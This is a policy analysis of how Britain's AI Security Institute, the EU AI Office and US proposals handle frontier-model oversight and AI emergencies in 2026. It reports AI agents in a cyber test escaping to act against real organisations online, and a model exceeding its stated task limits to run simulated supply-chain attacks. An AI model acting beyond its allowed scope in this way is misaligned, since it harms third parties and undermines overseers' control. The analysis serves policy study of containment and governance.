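Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal power than CAISI. It can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it can't delay a release, whatever it finds. But while CAISI went quiet in June 2026, the British institute kept publishing and got more money. In November the prime minister quoted its warnings to a parliamentary committee.

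### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It was modelled on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, with a chair from outside government who reported directly to the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator.

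Security officials were involved early. The taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, and academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, was the institute's interim director.

By late 2026 it was less obvious which department was in charge. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights as a DSIT minister, but in October he made his main statement on AI from the Cabinet Office. When the institute posted the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), its website still placed it in DSIT. No statute fixes where the institute belongs, so a prime minister can move it to another department without new legislation.

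### The new name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He wanted it to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and was to work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ.

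Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which was mostly true. It had tested models for hacking and weapons knowledge since 2023, and after the renaming it kept studying whether people could lose control of AI systems. The clearest change was the loss of some of its research on AI's effects on society.

### Testing Mythos and Astra

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders had little evidence of its capabilities beyond the company's own claims. The institute had early access and, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes, had run the same cyber tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with its predecessors. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models".

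In one kind of test, Mythos had to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In another test, it had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. It finished in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result supported Anthropic's claim about the model's skill but did not show whether it could break into a well-protected bank.

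In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer version's favour almost one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gave better evidence of progress, because no model had solved it before and the newer version solved it three times.

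The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports the institute's finding that, in a minority of cases, the model went beyond its task, even when the testers had spelled out the limits, and carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers. OpenAI still released the model, as it was free to do.

### The institute's own escaped agents

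On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. In 122 runs of the test, the institute found 19 such actions, spread over ten runs. The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026). The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

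The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to three days. This was an embarrassing failure for a body that advises others on containing AI, but it published an account within a week, whereas some companies took months to disclose similar incidents. Ministers do not seem to have held the incident against the institute, though it surely helped that nobody had been hurt. In the autumn they gave it another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*.

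### Seventeen days without new American models

In September Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to some American organisations. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which in the spring had wanted to put AI testing under the intelligence agencies (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

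In October, the White House reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models, according to a Telegraph report published in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked on the problem with the companies and the American government, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

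In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days when the institute had no access and conclude that it can't take access for granted. They would like the institute to depend less on early access, for instance by helping private British firms become trusted evaluators. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

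A British law would only partly have solved the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it can't force the White House to let an unreleased model leave the United States. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably release its model later in Britain, but the institute would at least see it before British users did.

### Who used the findings

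On 12 October Narayan announced that the government would expand its use of frontier models to repair its own software. The announcement followed two pilots in which the Government Cyber Unit found and addressed 1,352 flaws in 18 departments, so the institute's tests contributed at most indirectly. He also announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The NCSC, the culture and digital department and the institute are involved, but he did not name a lead agency. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, runs the wider programme against cyberattacks, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

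The institute had its most visible influence on 30 November. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs and had it published the same day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked the institute to draft international standards for the G20 group of large economies.

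The previous week, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham suspected that the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation, a review inside the department and another of cyber defences across government. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not mention the institute in connection with any of these. Reports of such attacks went to the NCSC, which received more in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

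Ministers directed the overall response, the NCSC dealt with attacks and the institute explained what the models could do. The institute did not take over the NCSC's role, and ministers never asked it to. This division of labour keeps the institute out of operations. It also means that when an AI emergency takes the form of a cyberattack, the government will still turn first to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ.

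### Money, or something else?

| | British institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget before autumn 2026 | About $80 million to $90 million | $10 million from Congress, plus a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | Roughly 30 in all |
| Publishing in 2026 | Results in April, May, August and September | Stopped in June on White House orders |
| Leadership in 2026 | A director in post during the autumn disputes | One director forced out after four days, another gone after three months, then an acting one |

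CAISI stopped publishing because the White House told it to, so capacity does not explain the difference. A larger staff can test a new model within days of its announcement and still have people free to write up the results, but CAISI had about the same money and staff in June as in April. A tenfold budget would not have changed the White House's instruction, and might have made more officials want to control CAISI.

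Britain also had fewer reasons for conflict than the United States. The institute's findings had no legal consequences, so GCHQ had little to gain from taking over its tests, whereas in Washington the NSA won the right to decide which models the government would review. The British government had no dispute with a developer comparable to the Pentagon's with Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company, and the models that caused the alarm in 2026 came mostly from California.

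The parliamentary system might explain some of the rest. Burnham had to answer MPs' questions in person, and an expert letter is useful for that. De Zoete also had to explain to a Commons committee why Anthropic had withheld a model. But members of Congress had asked about CAISI for months without much result. A British prime minister also normally controls a majority in the Commons, and so could silence the institute more easily than Trump could abolish an agency with a statutory basis.

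The most persuasive explanation is that ministers wanted the institute to be publicly visible. Britain has few other ways to influence American AI companies, and Burnham had promoted the institute at the United Nations in September. Trump could use export controls, military contracts and direct calls to the companies' chief executives, so a public testing centre was less useful to him. If this is right, the institute is funded partly because it is useful to ministers, and both its funding and its usefulness could shrink under a prime minister who finds its warnings inconvenient. Two countries are too few to separate these explanations properly.

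Despite its ties to the security services, the institute so far seems to have narrowed its focus rather than undergone conversion, in which an institution keeps its form but serves a new purpose. Conditions favoured conversion, since no law defined the institute's purpose and Kyle could change its emphasis with an announcement. But the institute already worked on security risks in 2023, it still publishes, and its letter to Burnham was about control over AI in general, not about foreign enemies. A harder test would be a finding that GCHQ wanted to keep secret because the flaw was useful for spying, though outsiders would probably never learn how the institute had handled it.

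### The argument over a law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of November 2026. A witness had complained to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the promised consultation had been repeatedly delayed and that the planned law would be too narrow to cover existing systems. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 British regulators deal with AI and that none specialises in it.

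In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published on 14 September, the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* had listed no bill on frontier AI. Not everyone outside government wants a single regulator either. Lord Harper, a Conservative, told the Lords in June that existing regulators should apply common principles, weighed against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

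In November the Commons committee on business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new regulator that can pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

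The committee would keep the regulator separate from the institute. Companies may be franker with testers who can't punish them, and the institute has gained its access on that basis. But a new regulator would start with few people who understand frontier models and would have to rely on the institute's judgement, much as NIST once relied on the NSA's. The argument for not giving the testers legal powers also weakens each time a company or a foreign government withholds a model.

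Ministers have preferred to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said they would explore using it for AI incidents, near misses and loss of control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that this created no new power, timetable or duty for developers. The bill mainly regulates essential services and the firms that run their computers, and would make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an escaped AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to tell the government, but the company that built the agent might not have to.

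## The EU AI Act: a regulator with legal powers and no say over national security

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires the company that built an AI model to report serious incidents involving it. The AI Office, a civilian body inside the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, fine developers and have a model taken off the European market. CAISI and Britain's institute, by contrast, depend on the companies' consent. But national governments kept national security out of the Act, and for most of 2026 the AI Office struggled to get the information it needed.

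### A draft written before ChatGPT

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the draft combined outright bans with a system of checks adapted from EU product safety law. How strictly it treated an AI system depended mostly on the system's purpose. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants would have to show that the program met set requirements before selling it, while the maker of a spam filter would not.

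This approach did not suit ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, because people can use it both to write poems and to rank job applicants. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) finds that ChatGPT's rapid spread surprised European policymakers, and that they added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose AI to the draft. National governments agreed on their version in December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its position in June 2023. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023.

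This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well. ChatGPT made the problem urgent and turned general-purpose AI from a side issue into the main one. A proposal with a legal basis, fines and civilian enforcers was already going through the legislature, so legislators could argue about what to add without first deciding what kind of body should be in charge. The governments' version, which ministers adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, already had a section on general-purpose AI that they had been negotiating for months.

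The draft left open how strict the new rules would be. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. Under the compromise, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

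Other governments also built on existing rules and institutions. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) notes that China had regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021. China then adopted rules for generative AI, after dropping some of the strictest requirements in its draft. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) calls the first such government order anywhere. The authority said that OpenAI had collected personal data unlawfully and had no age check to protect children. It treated the new technology as a privacy problem because it had the power to regulate privacy.

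None of this shows what would happen in an emergency. ChatGPT alarmed people but did little immediate harm, no intelligence service claimed authority over it, and legislators could take a year to respond. The Commission could not enforce the new rules until three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Starting from an existing draft also had a drawback. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) treats the 2021 proposal as a guide to how the EU understood AI risk before ChatGPT. That proposal was modelled on product safety law, which mostly concerns goods for sale, but the worst incidents in 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

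### What Article 2(3) leaves out

The national security exemption is in Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces. The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body exercises them. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts systems that are not on the European market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. An American contractor could therefore run a target-recognition system in Virginia and send the results to a European army without falling under the Act.

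The exemption rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act cites this clause. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but are not binding on their own. For military uses, the recital adds that international law is a more suitable framework for decisions about lethal force.

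EU judges have read the treaty clause more narrowly than governments would like. In 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on laws that made telephone and internet companies keep data for security purposes. It held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, so EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. According to the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), governments responded in 2021 by trying to write a broader exception, covering private companies too, into a proposed law on electronic privacy. They then put almost the same wording into the AI Act, which exempts security uses "regardless of the type of entity" involved. She thinks this arguably contradicts the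 court's case law, which would prevail over the Act if somebody brought a case.

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military systems. Slovenia proposed excluding national security as well when it chaired the governments' negotiations later that year, and Parliament accepted the final wording in the last round of talks. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, reported in 2025, based on leaked negotiating records, that France had pushed hardest for a broad exemption.

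### A program with two customers

Suppose a company in Lyon makes a program that searches security-camera footage for a particular face. If it sells the program only to an intelligence service, the Act does not apply. If it also sells the program to a city police force, the company must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as documenting how the program works and testing its accuracy. The Act also imposes duties on the police. The intelligence service can keep using the program as before, because recital 24 leaves that use outside the Act.

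If the intelligence service lends its copy to detectives investigating a burglary, the program comes under the Act, even if the loan is temporary. Whoever uses it for the burglary must then make sure that it complies. (Companies have time to prepare, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for systems of this kind to December 2027.)

These rules are fairly clear on paper, but applying them requires knowing whether a system is being used for national security or for policing. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also has police powers, so the same officers might search for a suspect's face first for an intelligence file and then for a prosecutor. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes a threat to national security from ordinary public disorder partly by how serious the threat is and whether it is present or foreseeable. As Vogiatzoglou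 points out, a developer can't apply that test when it puts a product on the market. A civilian inspector checking later would need access to secret work.

The exemption affects frontier models less than one might expect. A company that sells a model to the public isn't selling it exclusively for security purposes, so it keeps its duties even if armies also buy the model. The Commission's summary, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military or security purposes, but the article itself also exempts an intelligence service's use of an ordinary commercial product. The AI Office would have no authority over a model that a company built only for intelligence services, however dangerous it was. In an emergency, a national government could also put its intelligence service in charge of protecting the country without asking the AI Office.

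### Should security uses be exempt?

Other AI agreements have similar gaps. The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU and best known for its human rights convention, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. Vogiatzoglou finds this exclusion particularly hard to justify because the older human rights convention does not have one.

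The United States wrote separate AI rules for national security. President Biden's 2023 executive order exempted national security systems from most of its rules on agencies' use of AI and called for a memorandum to cover them, which he signed in October 2024. A framework published with the memorandum banned some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of others. The memorandum also made CAISI the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and assigned the NSA to run classified tests of cyber abilities. American security agencies therefore had written rules, though the executive branch was supervising itself. The EU has nothing comparable, because the Act leaves each of the 27 governments to decide what rules its security services follow. But the American arrangement depended on the president, whereas changing the Act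 requires the agreement of Parliament and a large majority of governments.

The best argument for the European exemption is that the EU has no general authority over its members' national security. Governments would probably not have passed the Act without some exemption. Secrecy is also reasonable, since an adversary who read the technical file on an intelligence service's software might learn how to avoid it. Supporters can add that national courts, parliaments and specialised oversight bodies already watch the security services. EU data protection law still applies when a service relies on personal data that private companies collected.

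The argument about authority is less convincing for private suppliers, which the EU regulates in many other ways. ECNL (2022), a civil society group that works on the law affecting non-profits, complained that the Slovenian text was unclear about companies that develop military systems on their own initiative. It also asked whether the exemption covered military work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The final wording exempts such companies if they sell only for military or security purposes, but it does not define national security. Critics fear that governments will stretch the term to cover areas such as border control. Vogiatzoglou notes that some governments have already invoked it to avoid scrutiny over the spyware Pegasus. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* questions the Act's claim to regulate AI uniformly across all sectors, because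 the Act leaves out so much.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep technical files from the public, but a weaker reason to drop the requirements. A government could require an accuracy test and keep the results secret. The objection to letting a Brussels office inspect an intelligence service is much stronger, but using a national inspector with a security clearance would largely resolve it.

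### The AI Office's powers

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the powers the AI Office has had since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and other information about a general-purpose model. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

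The Commission can also demand that a developer reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A company with inadequate safeguards faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Unlike the FDA, the AI Office does not approve products before they go on sale.

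### Five months to get Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, these powers were still four months away. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the model, which the British institute had already tested. OpenAI had offered the Commission its own cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had not decided whether it would go for testing to the AI Office, to the Commission's digital department or to ENISA, the EU's civilian cybersecurity agency.

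In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. This needed the American government's approval, and StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială* relays a CNBC report that American officials had at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. Then the June export-control order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Business Standard, reports that the restrictions further complicated months of talks about what ENISA could see. The AI Office could not resist the order, because its enforcement powers had not begun and, although they allow it to take a model away from Europeans, they do not allow it to make an American company supply one.

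On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received it three months earlier. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, though OpenAI had given the agency GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch.

The Act probably did not produce this access, although Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* presents the access as one of the first practical uses of the Act's rules on systemic risk. Anthropic made its offer more than two months before the Commission's powers began, and those powers did not get ENISA the latest version, though they may have helped to conclude the talks. The Act might not cover a model that a company offers only to American organisations, because its duties apply only to models on the European market.

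Public accounts of the talks mention the Commission and ENISA but no national cyber or intelligence agency that acted before them. This is only weak evidence that none did, since an intelligence service would probably not announce that it had approached Anthropic.

### Questions about the escaped agents

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. In late August, after the July incidents, it sent formal requests to developers of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received separate requests about their training data and copyright. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, cites a Euronews report that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In September a Commission spokesman said it was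 high time developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover what happened, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agents escaped from tests, so this is a serious argument if the model being tested was still unreleased. The exclusion follows from the Act's origins in product safety law.

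The Commission has several possible replies. The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so it should not cover later tests of that model. It also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A test that reaches another company's computers has left the laboratory, although the phrase was probably meant for planned trials. The most useful reply may be in Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. But it applies only to developers of models on the European market, so a company that kept a dangerous model entirely in-house could fall outside it.

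On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The legal duty to report is of little use for incidents a company hasn't noticed.

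When the EU itself was attacked, another body was responsible for the defence. On 19 November the Commission confirmed that attackers using AI had targeted EU systems. Staff had discovered the attack on 22 October and shut down several applications, some of which were still offline four weeks later. Báo Quảng Ninh's *EU xác nhận bị tấn công mạng bằng trí tuệ nhân tạo* names CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber response team, as the body in charge of protecting them. CERT-EU is civilian, so the EU did not have to turn to an intelligence service, as Britain does with the NCSC. But it protects only the EU's institutions, so German authorities would handle a similar attack on a German hospital.

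The AI Office has been more open than its American counterparts. On 16 November it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on its enforcement work and recent incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It has also been much slower. The US government shut down Fable 5 about a day after hearing of the jailbreak. In early December, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still preparing to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026).

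Some of the delay protects the companies, which get written questions, a deadline and eventually a decision they can challenge in court. Anthropic had none of these safeguards in June. The Commission could act faster if a model on sale in Europe were doing obvious damage, but it has not yet had to. If it does open proceedings, the companies will probably rely on the research exclusion, and EU judges may have to decide whether the Commission's power to regulate products extends to work inside a California laboratory.

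## Proposals to keep a civilian body in the lead, and the objections

Several American proposals aim to give a civilian body both the speed of the June 2026 shutdown and the kind of procedure the European Commission follows. Some treat a lack of legal authority as the main problem, while others would start by naming a leader or hiring more people who can test a model.

### A review agency with emergency powers

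Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency and, separately, a narrow emergency power to act on its findings. He would build the agency around CAISI and give it a protected budget and leaders with fixed, staggered terms. He wants to prevent a repeat of June, when officials heard a warning from one company and had no standard way to check it.

Under his plan, a frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release. If somebody later made a credible claim of acute danger, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. The agency would have 30 days to get independent validation and write a determination. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse, and courts could review the result. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout.

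The remedy would depend on the finding. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer might only have to patch the model and monitor its use. If people could get past the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could restrict access until the developer fixed them. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order, a classified review and "interagency escalation". Rasser does not say who would decide after that escalation, when the security agencies would have the strongest claim to take over.

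### Seventy-two hours with a reported flaw

Suppose a maker of hospital software reports on Monday morning that users can get a newly released model to write working attacks on its product. Rasser sets only the overall deadlines, so the steps between them are one guess at how an agency might use the time.

| Time | What the agency does | How a president could go around it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Receives the prompts and the model's answers, and opens an emergency review | The software maker's chief executive phones a cabinet secretary, and the White House acts on the call |
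| Monday, 3 p.m. | Tells the developer exactly what the claim is and asks for its records | The Commerce Department sends an export-control letter that evening |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Repeats the attack and compares the result with its pre-release tests | The NSA runs its own test and briefs the president in secret |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Tries the same prompts on older and rival models to see what the new one adds | The president presses the agency's head for a particular finding |
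| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Confirms the attack on one product, and orders a patch and closer monitoring | The president finds this too mild and shuts the model down under another law |
| Within 30 more days | Gets independent validation and issues a written determination, or the order lapses | Officials keep the restriction going under a law with no deadline |

Three days is very little time to test a frontier model. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one claim against results it already held, not starting a new evaluation. This answer works for a model that has been through the 30-day review, but much less well for a foreign open-source model or one that a company uses only internally, because the agency might have no earlier results to check against.

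The first night is a bigger problem. Rasser puts the order after the review, so anyone who knew the trick could keep using it until Thursday. A president who feared an attack on hospitals that night would have good reason not to wait for the review. Congress could reduce the temptation by letting the agency immediately suspend the affected feature for a day or two while it tested the claim.

Rasser would add a new power without removing the old ones, so most of the detours in the table would remain lawful. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, only the Commerce Department could block a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's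 control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a high threshold, which Amazon's jailbreak might not have met.

FISA also had an exclusivity clause, and President Bush ignored it. The clause would probably hold better for AI, because a company would know that the government had ordered it to switch off a model and could quickly go to court, whereas the people Bush wiretapped did not know about the surveillance. But the company would have to be willing to sue, and in June Anthropic complied and negotiated instead.

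### Naming the leader beforehand

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that CAISI become the government's interagency lead for AI risks, with enough money for the job. It also called for contingency plans, regular exercises with companies, and reviews after each incident. The aim was to keep agencies from having to work out their roles in the middle of a crisis, as they had to five months later with Mythos. The White House hastily set up a task force, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, and CISA still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

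But CNAS also proposed a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. In an emergency, officials could argue that either CAISI or this group was in charge, and the group would be closer to the president. An administration that gave CAISI the lead role could also take it away, as Trump did to the health department in March 2020.

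Mengesha and colleagues propose assigning a lead institution to each class of crisis. They borrow a method from defence planning, in which planners work out what a government would need to be able to do across many possible futures, without trying to predict the most likely one.

They began with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three either-or questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers, up to eight per class. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. They did this to avoid the bias in FEMA's old scenarios, most of which were about terrorism.

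They then listed capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, the raters judged whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government could then set priorities by its own rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in the most scenarios or covering only the worst scenarios.

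The full exercise has 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs to judge, but the pilot covered only 13 capabilities. Each rating came from one or two members of the research team. The raters judged that a government would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. Coordination ranked high under most of the rules they tried. The paper presents these results as illustrations. The advice to name a lead early is easy to follow, though, and doesn't depend much on the scores.

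The method does not favour civilians. A government could assign cyberattacks to the NSA and still follow every step.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act and what they would then do. A public authority would compare the plans, and could discover before a crisis that two agencies both expected to lead. The registry might make assigned roles harder to ignore. But it would need frank plans, and an agency hoping to expand its role might prefer to stay vague.

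China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Chinese emergency law divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Officials and companies therefore have a common vocabulary and a list of tasks before an incident occurs.

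This is a working example of assigning tasks in advance, but a less clear example of assigning command. The list does not establish which ministry would lead, and the guidelines are mainly instructions for companies. Zhang and colleagues call China's mechanisms for preparedness underdeveloped and find that current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. China's case also offers little evidence about civilian control in the American sense, because the Communist Party commands both the ministries and the army.

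### Testers now, and reserves for later

Leicht and Phillips-Robins want to begin voluntary reviews through CAISI and expand its staff before Congress acts, so that officials have tests to use before they resort to a ban. Some preparations must start much earlier. A software company can repair a flaw within weeks once it has a model that finds it, but producing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take far longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that a company that discovers a biological danger in its own model will keep quiet if it expects an arbitrary shutdown. A regular channel for such reports would give it less reason to do so.

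Even a larger CAISI could not keep every kind of specialist on its staff. Labrador's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a national reserve of AI experts whom the government would vet and train beforehand and call up for short periods. The report says that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. A top-secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take from six months to more than a year. One of the quicker hiring routes excludes people from for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.

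Labrador would also put some experts on retainer through "zero-hour" contracts. In November House Republicans proposed a smaller version, a pilot programme at CISA to bring in specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

Reservists would have conflicts of interest. Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, and few would sell them for a few weeks of government work. In an emergency over an Anthropic model, the best-qualified reservist might work for OpenAI. The government could ask such a person to explain how an attack works and have somebody else decide what to do about the model.

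### The bills in Congress

By the end of November, members of Congress had introduced several bills that would give oversight of frontier models to a named agency. None of the four below had got past committee.

| Bill | Who would act | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
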